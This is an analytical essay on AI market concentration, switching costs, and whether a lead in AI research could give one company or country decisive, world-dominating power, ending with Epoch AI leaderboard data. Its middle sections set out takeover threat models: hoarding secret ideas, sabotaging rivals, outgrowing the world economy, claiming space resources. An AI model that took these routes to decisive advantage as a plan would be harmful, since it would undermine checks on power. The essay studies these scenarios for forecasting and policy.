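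Some distance develops only after a customer has chosen a seller, as the company stores its data with that provider, builds tools around the provider's model and trains its staff to use them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that many large customers therefore depend on one provider even though the market has several. More firms now use multiple models, but Demirer and colleagues found that most firms still do most of their work with one. This dependence helps small sellers keep their customers when they compete with the market leader, but it also helps the leader, which has more customers to keep.

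Companies can reduce this cost with software that sends each request to whichever model suits it best. *The Inference Bottleneck* predicts that such routing will make switching easier over time. A specialist could then win the few requests it handles better than anyone else, without persuading customers to move everything. But routing could also let a developer whose model is slightly better at everything take over much faster.

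### How many options buyers consider

Whether a popular product takes the whole market may depend on how many alternatives each buyer will consider. Lamberson (2016), in *Winner-take-all or long tail?*, began with Arthur's model, in which every sale makes a product more attractive and one product eventually wins. But markets for books, music and web browsers don't end up with a single product, even though popularity helps in all of them. In 2015, for example, Chrome had 34.7% of American browser use, Internet Explorer 28.3%, Safari 20.3% and Firefox 11%.

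Lamberson's explanation is that people choose in two steps. Someone shopping for a camera first rules out every model that is too heavy, too expensive or has too little zoom, then looks at which of the remaining cameras sell best. In the simulation, each product and buyer has a position in a space of characteristics. A buyer rejects any product beyond a certain distance, then picks from the rest by weighing popularity and closeness.

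When buyers accept a very wide range of products, one product takes the market, as in Arthur's model. When they accept a very narrow range, the market splits about evenly, because a product's popularity can't attract people who have already ruled it out. When they accept a moderate range, a few products sell very well and many others each sell a little. This third result appeared under many assumptions about buyers' tastes and the range of products. Lamberson thinks video recorders ended with one winner, VHS, because there were only a few formats and buyers were willing to consider all of them.

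AI agents that shop for people can compare thousands of options that a person would never have time to look at. But according to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), early studies suggest that language models choose more uniformly than people do and concentrate their purchases on a few typical products. Millions of customers who use the same model might then behave almost like one customer. The products they favour may change, though, because the studies also found that a model update could shift market shares substantially.

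Shopping agents could also help small sellers. A customer with unusual needs may buy the best-known product because finding a better match takes too long. An agent given a description of those needs could find the match in seconds. Lamberson cites evidence that the internet lengthened the long tail of less popular products, even though it also made it easier to see what was popular. The effect of AI agents will depend on whether they search for what the individual customer wants or default to what customers usually want.

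### Make or buy

Firms also face a kind of distance when they divide up their work. A restaurant cooks its own food because the chef, the waiters and the menu have to be coordinated every evening, but it buys its electricity. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its other decisions, or if it is hard to write a contract that covers what might go wrong. Otherwise an outside specialist is usually cheaper. Economists call this choice the "make or buy" decision, and it limits how large firms become.

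Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) uses this idea to argue that people who fear giant AI systems are repeating an old mistake about giant firms. Marx and Engels predicted that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would merge into a few huge companies. Many people found this plausible, and some still do. Hanson says most scholars now think firms would not become so large even without regulation, because the benefits of coordination run out. He also thinks people underestimate how hard it is to build large software systems without dividing them into parts.

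Hanson wrote the essay in response to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report published the same year. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services, such as translating, designing systems, testing them and monitoring them in use. Even improving AI would be a set of services, and one system could learn how to do a task while another does it. Together the services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could do, but each would have too narrow a job to give it a reason to take over the world. Different firms could supply the services, and people could inspect what passes between them.

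This argument is about whether the work comes in large pieces that are inefficient to split, unlike Hanson's usual argument, which is about lumpy innovation.

AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that Drexler's separate services would probably come first, since they need less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In deep learning, a system that learns a whole task from start to finish has often replaced one that engineers built from separate stages, first in computer vision and then in language. Another critic whom Hanson quotes argued that many services would need the same underlying abilities, such as a broad understanding of the world, so building them separately for each service would be wasteful.

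Peter McCluskey, who was mildly persuaded by Drexler, worried that people who divide the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals and check each one might find it hours or months later than an agent working alone would. He couldn't think of a realistic case where such a delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but this example came close enough to unsettle him. He also suggested that people may underestimate decentralised systems because they are hard to picture, as many once underestimated markets.

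Hanson accepted that efficiency could produce large services but thought the critics were too quick to dismiss what economists know about firms. He added that machine learning systems already have a lot of internal structure and that larger ones would need more. Later evidence favours Shah on performance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which groups of AI agents often did no better than one strong agent with good tools, and sometimes did worse.

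But even if unified systems work best, several companies could each own one. A car works better when it is designed as a whole than when it is assembled from unrelated workshops' parts, and the world still has many carmakers. Shah's argument is about how much one system can do, but the number of such systems depends on how much they cost to build and how much their customers' needs differ.

### Whether AI makes firms larger

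Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will change what firms make themselves and what they buy, and expect larger firms and more concentrated industries. They begin with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning, that the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. The manager of a café knows what the neighbourhood likes but can't easily put it all in a report. Even if every manager wrote such a report, nobody at headquarters could read and combine them all. AI weakens both obstacles by turning more local knowledge into data and by processing far more of it.

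Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns two cafés with one whose managers own them. Managers work harder to improve a café they own, because they keep more of the benefit if they fall out with headquarters. Headquarters, on the other hand, can make the cafés work together. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value, before any multiplication, that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

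λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make the manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership may still be better below that threshold, for instance if headquarters' work is especially important.

The model then adds a limit on how much information headquarters can handle. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can follow only *K* of them, the condition becomes

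λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed 2.4 to justify central control if headquarters can follow half of the cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, the threshold drops to 1.2, so a much smaller benefit from coordination is enough.

Retailers provide early examples. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. These changes are only indirect evidence about AI, because they came from older information technology and other causes, such as cheaper shipping and private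 investors buying up small businesses.

AI may also give firms less reason to do work in-house by helping them compare suppliers, draft detailed contracts and check that suppliers keep to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention the related possibility that some of headquarters' knowledge could become easy to transfer to local managers, helping them manage without headquarters. They expect central coordination to work better where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another, but they allow that people may remain better at rare cases, that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, and that the law may require a human doctor or pilot to stay in charge.

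Their argument is about firms that use AI, and doesn't imply that only one firm will sell it. If every café chain doubled in size, there would be fewer chains, but probably still many. Larger customers could even help smaller AI developers, since a large retailer can afford to test several models or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What general-purpose models do to distance

General-purpose models lower distance costs because the same product serves very different customers. A single model can translate a contract, write a program and explain a medical result, tasks that once needed separate software. *Monopolistic Competition and General Purpose Products* (1988) studied such products using the circle model, where a more general product has a lower distance cost. It found that strong forces push sellers to make their products more general than would be best for society.

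In the earlier example, lowering the distance cost *t* from $4 to $1 reduces the number of sellers from ten to five and the markup from 40 cents to 20. At a distance cost of 16 cents, only two sellers remain, and the markup is 8 cents. Anyone watching only prices as they fell would think the market was becoming more competitive, although losing one more seller would now leave a monopoly.

Cheap customisation can have a similar effect. A developer can adapt one model to a bank or a school with a page of instructions or some extra training, so it can serve many positions on the circle without paying the full fixed cost for each. Manufacturers gained some of this ability when computer-controlled machines let them switch quickly between versions of a product. *Flexible Manufacturing and Market Structure* (Eaton and Schmitt, 1994) concluded that this flexibility encourages concentration, because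 a flexible firm can fill gaps in the market before a competitor arrives, or merge with its rivals. *Technology Choice and Market Structure* (Norman and Thisse, 1999) found that flexible firms compete harder on price, but this deters newcomers, so customers may not benefit.

Norman and Thisse also described two limits. Moving a flexible process to a very different product can be expensive, and newcomers can use specialised technology to make a niche product. For AI, a small model trained only to read X-rays might be cheaper or more accurate than a general one, though it would lose that advantage if general models improved enough. Open-weight models also weaken the leader's position, because they let many firms customise a general model without training it first.

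The effect may be the reverse for companies that build products on these models. A firm that makes software for dentists can rent a general model instead of developing its own, which lowers its fixed cost. If *F* falls from $4 to $1 in the first example, the number of sellers rises from ten to twenty. The same technology could therefore leave a few developers selling models and many firms selling products that use them, unless the developers make those products too.

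AI reduces some kinds of distance much more than others. It makes language less of a barrier, speeds up the search for suppliers, and can help a company rewrite its software to work with a different developer's model. It does less to reduce delays set by the speed of light, the need for local knowledge that nobody has recorded, or a customer's suspicion of a foreign government. Some requirements must be met however good the model is. A hospital that may not send its records abroad can't use even the best model on them unless the developer opens a data centre in the country or lets the hospital run the model itself.

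## When a lead in AI becomes dominance

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overrule all the others, even if takeoff is gradual and many projects take part. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still put the chance of a single project getting such an advantage at 30% or more, whether or not it chose to use it.

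### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo began with military history. He borrowed the rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier. He thought Germany in 1939 could have beaten everyone in 1910 combined. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived.

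No country has ever had a 30-year lead over all the others, because several great powers always stayed close enough to check one another. But if progress becomes 10 times as fast, what used to take 30 years will take three, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for dominance.

One reader pointed out a gap in the analogy, which is that Germany in 1939 had modern factories, trained soldiers and a large population, whereas an AI project might be 30 years ahead in its own technology and have none of these. The better comparison is a single company sent back 30 years, which would need time, and probably a government's help, to turn its knowledge into power.

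Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer a common objection to his view, that a project can't overpower the rest of the world unless it invents more than the rest of the world does. In the model, each project discovers ideas, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose ten projects each find 10 ideas a year and publish them all, while an eleventh finds 12 a year and publishes none. After five years, the ten can each use 500 ideas and the eleventh can use 560, although it made only about a tenth of the discoveries.

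This works only if the hoard stays secret and the project can pay its bills without selling its best ideas. Kokotajlo thought both were possible for a few years. He didn't expect secrets to escape 10 to 100 times faster just because research had sped up, since people would still be doing the leaking and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. As for money, DeepMind's parent company was then covering losses of roughly a billion dollars a year. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

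In the scenario he considered plausible, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, which implies that progress is 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then. Elsewhere he assumed a speedup of 10 to 100 times, at which six months equals 5 to 50 years. Six months matches a 30-year lead only if the speedup is at least 60 times.

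### Ideas and clock time

A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the follower gains 10 ideas a year, 30 hoarded ideas give the leader a three-year lead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas give a lead of only about four months.

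The lead doesn't shrink like this if all projects share nothing with each other. Each project then speeds up only as its own ideas accumulate, so a follower on the same path stays the same amount of time behind. Kokotajlo compared such projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second still passes every point three seconds after the first.

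He then supposed that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Public research speeds up both projects at the same time, so the follower no longer has to reach the leader's position before it speeds up. If each project used to gain 9 public ideas and 1 of its own every year, and now gains 90 and 10, a 30-idea lead shrinks from three years to 0.3. Even if the leader now finds 12 ideas of its own each year to the follower's 10, after three years it is only 36 ideas ahead, which the follower can make up in a little over four months.

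*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that leaves out this distinction. Under this doctrine, once AI does all the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong, but he defended two parts of it. He still thought that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were fairly common in technology, and that faster progress reduces the lead a project needs for dominance. The second point doesn't make the argument work, because the lead needed is the same number of ideas at any speed. Thirty years at 10 ideas a year, three years at 100 and 0.3 years at 1,000 all come to 300 ideas. A project that starts with 30 secret ideas therefore needs ten times as many, however fast everyone is moving. Kokotajlo likewise concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout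 such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

Dominance might still be possible for a project that does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo thought that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He didn't say how he arrived at that figure, but a larger share does let a project build a lead faster. If the world finds 1,000 ideas a year, a project that finds and hoards 30% of them will have the 300 secret ideas it needs within a year, while one that finds and hoards 1% will take 30 years.

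### What a project gives up by not trading

Christiano's more basic objection was that a project that refuses to trade can't keep up. Companies constantly use one another's private inventions by buying products that contain them. A company that sells nothing has less money to spend on these products, or on chips and energy. Christiano thought AI progress depended mostly on inputs like these, along with data and other software, while Kokotajlo gave more credit to rare, talented people talking face to face.

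Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could support a project for several years. This becomes harder if AI makes the economy grow quickly. Suppose an investor pays for a tenth of all AI research, and everyone else's spending on it triples each year. If the investor's budget doesn't grow, its share will fall to 0.4% after three years.

The project would also have to be enormous. Suppose computing takes up a fifth of world spending. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need to spend over a tenth of world output, or about $10 trillion a year at today's level. Christiano said that anyone who could do this would be a coalition of states rather than a project. His doubts were about companies, and he agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped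 up.

Kokotajlo suggested that a government could also fund a secret project by taxing an economy that was booming because of publicly available AI. The project's budget would then grow with the economy even though the project sold nothing. He also thought a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and persuasion, without fighting it. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, proposed that companies could earn money and keep their secrets by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. That helps, although rivals can still learn something from an AI model's answers.

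Rivals could respond by forming a coalition and pooling their research. Kokotajlo doubted that this would stop the leader, because a large coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries secret, and the leader could use them too. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength, which would be a multipolar outcome, rather than a single coalition of everyone against the leader.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also warn that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. But they add that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

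### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could become dominant without a war, just by growing its economy faster than everyone else.

If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size never changes. One that starts at 60 and another that starts at 40 will always have a ratio of 1.5. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work, because countries will be able to spend their output on building more workers, who will produce more output. He represents this with the equation

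*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. If *k* is 0.001, the country with an output of 60 starts by growing 6% a year and the other 4%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
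|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 13.5 | 93% |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. Like the equation for software, this one reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 16.7 years for the larger economy. That economy's share passes 99% only about a month earlier. One country can therefore become almost the whole world economy only if growth gets extremely fast. Davidson thinks growth might get that fast, with output eventually doubling in weeks.

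Like the trailing car in Kokotajlo's example, the smaller country is also no further behind in time than when it started. It takes 8.3 years to reach 60, where its rival began, and reaches 600 in year 23.3, 8.3 years after its rival did.

Davidson then works through four objections, each of which adds a condition.

When countries trade with each other, their growth is more like that of a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size. In the equation, a country that starts with 25% of output against a bloc with 75% has only 10% after ten years. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates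 that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States lost access to those machines, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with most of the world's output would still have most of it afterwards, so it could accept the loss, separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get a better deal. Dominance would then also require a willingness to give up some output in the short term.

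The earlier the break happens, the longer it delays the larger country. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate is proportional to output, so losing two-thirds of output triples the time left before growth explodes. At the start of the example, the larger country would have to wait 50 years instead of 17. In year 15, it would have to wait five years instead of 20 months. The larger country also loses some of its share of world output if it depends on imports more than others do. If its output falls from 60 to 10 while the rest of the world's falls from 40 to 20, its share drops from 60% to a third.

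The objection Davidson finds most convincing is diffusion, in which followers copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology. DeepSeek built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, one published graph gave rivals an important clue about how to build something similar. Competitors can also hack the leader's computers and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

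A leader could block some of this, but its own companies would have strong reasons not to cooperate. AI supplies thinking, which is worth more when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. Davidson gives the example of American AI telling German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. The first robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several American AI companies compete for this business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

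To outgrow everyone, the leading country would have to stop its companies from making such deals, which would make it poorer in the meantime. It would therefore need to be well coordinated and try hard to prevent diffusion. Davidson can imagine this happening after a coup by a small group, or if the United States and its allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries. Some people already favour policies that point towards the second possibility. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

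If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, they set a precedent for 26 of the 51 to do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc, so its members need some reason to trust one another. Davidson suggests a shared ideology, commitments that AI helps to enforce, or, within a single country, a government able to stop any group from breaking away.

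Even a leader that met all these conditions might lose its advantage later, when technology reached its limits and others caught up. Davidson thinks it could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output could make its position permanent by taking 90% of the rest of that energy. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, the leader would keep its dominance but not increase it.

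A country with a dominant economy might also be unable to dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have dealt with this. He thought that a country with such a large economic lead would probably have the technology to disable an enemy's nuclear forces, but said this was more speculative.

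### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, but hardly any of the world's factories or machines.

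It would then need to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world has, before anyone else developed comparable AI. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. But if the company spent $1 trillion on machines that could build copies of themselves, and their number doubled every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion worth.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the machines doubled every two months, the company would have only $23 trillion worth after nine months. If they took a year to double, which is roughly what Davidson expects soon after AI can do all human work, it would have $1.7 trillion worth. A shorter lead also makes the task harder, because a company only three months ahead would need its machines to double about every ten days.

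Davidson later decided that he had underestimated the company's chances. He had counted time from when AI first matches people at all cognitive work, but now thought he should count from the end of the explosion in software. AI would be far more capable by then, and might design machines that reproduce much faster.

A company has one advantage over a country because it can decide for itself what to sell and to whom. To prevent diffusion, a monopolist would only have to restrain itself, whereas the American government would have to restrain many competing businesses. But the company would have to persuade its government not to intervene while it built up enough industry to threaten the state. ASML and other suppliers could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and sell to the runner-up.

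### Whether automated laboratories leak less

Davidson's argument was published by Forethought with a warning that he held his conclusions lightly. He was least sure about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to its rivals, which Kokotajlo thought he had overestimated. Copying takes people time, and research might speed up a hundredfold without making them copy any faster. If human engineers then needed a year to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, the leader would have made a century's progress at the old rate by the time they finished, and the copy would be worthless.

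Like Bostrom, Kokotajlo expected fewer leaks once AI does all the research, because no employees would know the secrets. He thought a company could stop its AIs from leaking far more easily than it could stop a whole industry's workers. He also expected more capable AI to defend its computers better against less capable attackers. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it entered an intelligence explosion well ahead of other countries and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

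Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than imitation. A follower with a finished robot to examine already knows that the design works, so copying the robot should be easier for its AI than inventing it was for the leader's. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI. They disagreed because Kokotajlo expected the followers' AI to be months behind, and therefore much worse, when it mattered.

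Davidson partly conceded this point. He estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. Germany might then be unable to copy American products in time, even with help from Chinese AI. But he expected the software explosion to end eventually, which would let the followers' AI catch up. If building the new factories and robots still took years, the followers could compete in that stage. Kokotajlo thought industrial growth would come too quickly for this, and that the leader would use its advantage to slow its rivals down.

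Fewer leaks don't necessarily mean less diffusion. An automated laboratory might lose secrets much less often and still lose its entire lead in one theft, because a stolen copy of the AI that does its research would amount to its whole research staff, rather than the one piece of knowledge in a stolen document.

### What faster growth does to a lead

We can use a simple model of diffusion to work out who is right under which assumptions. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that a follower makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader each month by copying. Suppose the follower is 10 points behind, gains half a point a month by itself and closes 10% of the gap each month by copying. It would need eleven months to catch a leader that has stopped. Its initial pace of 1.5 points a month would close the gap in less than seven,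 but it slows down because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan chose the scenario for illustration and fitted the 81% to it, so the figure doesn't measure how much any real laboratory copies.

If the leader keeps moving, the gap settles at a level where the follower gains exactly as much each month as the leader does. With *v* for the leader's monthly progress, *a* for the follower's own research and δ for the fraction of the gap it copies each month, that level is

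(*v* − *a*)/δ.

Dividing by the leader's speed gives the follower's delay in months:

(1 − *a*/*v*)/δ.

If each month the leader gains 2 points and the follower gains half a point from its own research plus 10% of the gap by copying, the gap settles at 15 points, or 7.5 months of the leader's progress. The table shows how different kinds of speed-up change the gap.

| What changes | Gap | Delay |
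|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points | 7.5 months |
| Both projects' research becomes ten times as fast | 150 points | 7.5 months |
| Research and copying both become ten times as fast | 15 points | About 3 weeks |
| Only the leader's research becomes ten times as fast | 195 points | 9.75 months |
| Both projects' research becomes ten times as fast, and secrecy halves copying | 300 points | 15 months |

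Kokotajlo's view that copying stays at human speed corresponds to the second row. The follower's delay is still 7.5 months, but ten times as much progress now happens in that time, which may be enough for the leader to win. Davidson's view that AI speeds up imitation as much as invention corresponds to the third row, where faster growth shortens the delay and the capability gap stays the same. The delay grows only if the leader improves its own research more than the follower does, or keeps more of it secret.

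The gap eventually settles at these levels, but a short takeoff may end before it reaches them. If the follower copies 10% of the gap each month, the gap takes about seven months to move halfway to its new level. In a one-month takeoff, diffusion would do little to help the follower unless copying also sped up.

Gan's model also leaves out how success can lead to further success. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes two such feedbacks. A bloc of countries with better AI uses more of it, and a bloc that uses more AI learns how to improve it. Diffusion narrows the gaps in both technology and use. If hardware isn't in short supply and the technology gap doesn't directly widen itself, a lead grows only when the product of the two feedback rates is greater than the product of the two rates at which the gaps would otherwise close.

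Suppose the gap in technology and the gap in use would each close by 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, diffusion outweighs the feedback and both gaps halve in about seven years. If each adds 30%, the feedback outweighs diffusion and both gaps double in about the same time. Neither case involves an intelligence explosion, so a lead can also turn into dominance during a slow takeoff.

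Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about half of them, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, while in about a fifth, the two were converging. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. In 96% of the cases with a hundredfold gap, the technology gap was self-reinforcing, as it might be if only the leader had automated AI research. But the range Sytsma chose made the technology gap self-reinforcing in more than 60% of all the simulations. In most of the other 4%, the leader pulled ahead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

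The slower kind of dominance was much easier to prevent. Sytsma tested a policy in which, once the leader is five times as rich, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies needed to expand. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where the technology gap wasn't self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of those where it was.

In the simple version of Sytsma's model, speeding everything up equally wouldn't change whether a lead grows or shrinks. If AI makes both feedbacks and both kinds of diffusion ten times as fast, a gap that would have halved or doubled in seven years does so in about eight months. Faster growth turns a shrinking lead into a growing one only if it strengthens the feedbacks more than it speeds up diffusion.

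## How concentrated AI markets are and how long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 has had the longest lead of any AI model since the start of 2023. The research group Epoch AI calculated in July 2026 that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. In the same analysis, the longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

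Epoch calculates the index from more than 50 benchmarks. A model takes the lead if it scores higher than every earlier model, by any margin, and keeps it until a later model scores higher. Epoch thinks several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant improvements.

Leads may have shortened partly because progress sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, 352 days of progress comes to nearly 8 points. At the later rate, the same gain takes about six months. The median lead fell much further, to seven weeks, so faster progress can't be the whole explanation.

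### Models and laboratories

Seventeen models took the lead between GPT-4's time at the top and the end of June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, though the correct count is 16, and describes the short leads as a sign of much fiercer competition. But in many of these changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. When a company releases new models more often, each one leads for less time, even if the company stays ahead.

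Epoch's dates and scores can also be used to work out how long each laboratory led. The table starts with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Leading laboratory | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
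| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Still ahead on 30 June 2026 | 201 |

The lead passed between laboratories only five times in these two years, and OpenAI held it 83% of the time. If we treat each laboratory's share of days in the lead as a market share, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 7,000 (equivalent to 1.4 equal-sized firms), which is far more concentrated than seven-week leads would suggest.

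OpenAI's lead was often tiny, however. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that beat every earlier one, and OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had come out seven weeks earlier, scored 161.3. At 15 points a year, a 0.3-point gap is about a week of progress and much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. A customer choosing between the two would have had little reason to care which scored higher.

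Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, which can change the record of which model led when. In the scores Epoch used for a study of data up to late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points, enough to have led for two weeks in February and March. By July its score had been revised to 155.1, and under the revised scores it had never led.

### The leaders in late 2026

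By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's two-point lead equaled about seven weeks of progress. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

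In November the top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a top model can't necessarily replace the people who use it.

Other tests put different companies first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which predate GPT-6.2 Astra, show how much the order depends on the task:

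| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

At the end of November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a different choice of fields might have produced a different winner.

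These results make a single "lead" hard to define, since a company could be months ahead in programming and behind in everything else.

### Open-weight followers

Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has widened slightly.

Epoch measured the lag by taking the best open-weight model available each day and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each using a different random sample of the benchmark scores. This test is generous because a model can pass it and still probably be worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to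 six months.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is about six and a half months of progress at 15 points a year.

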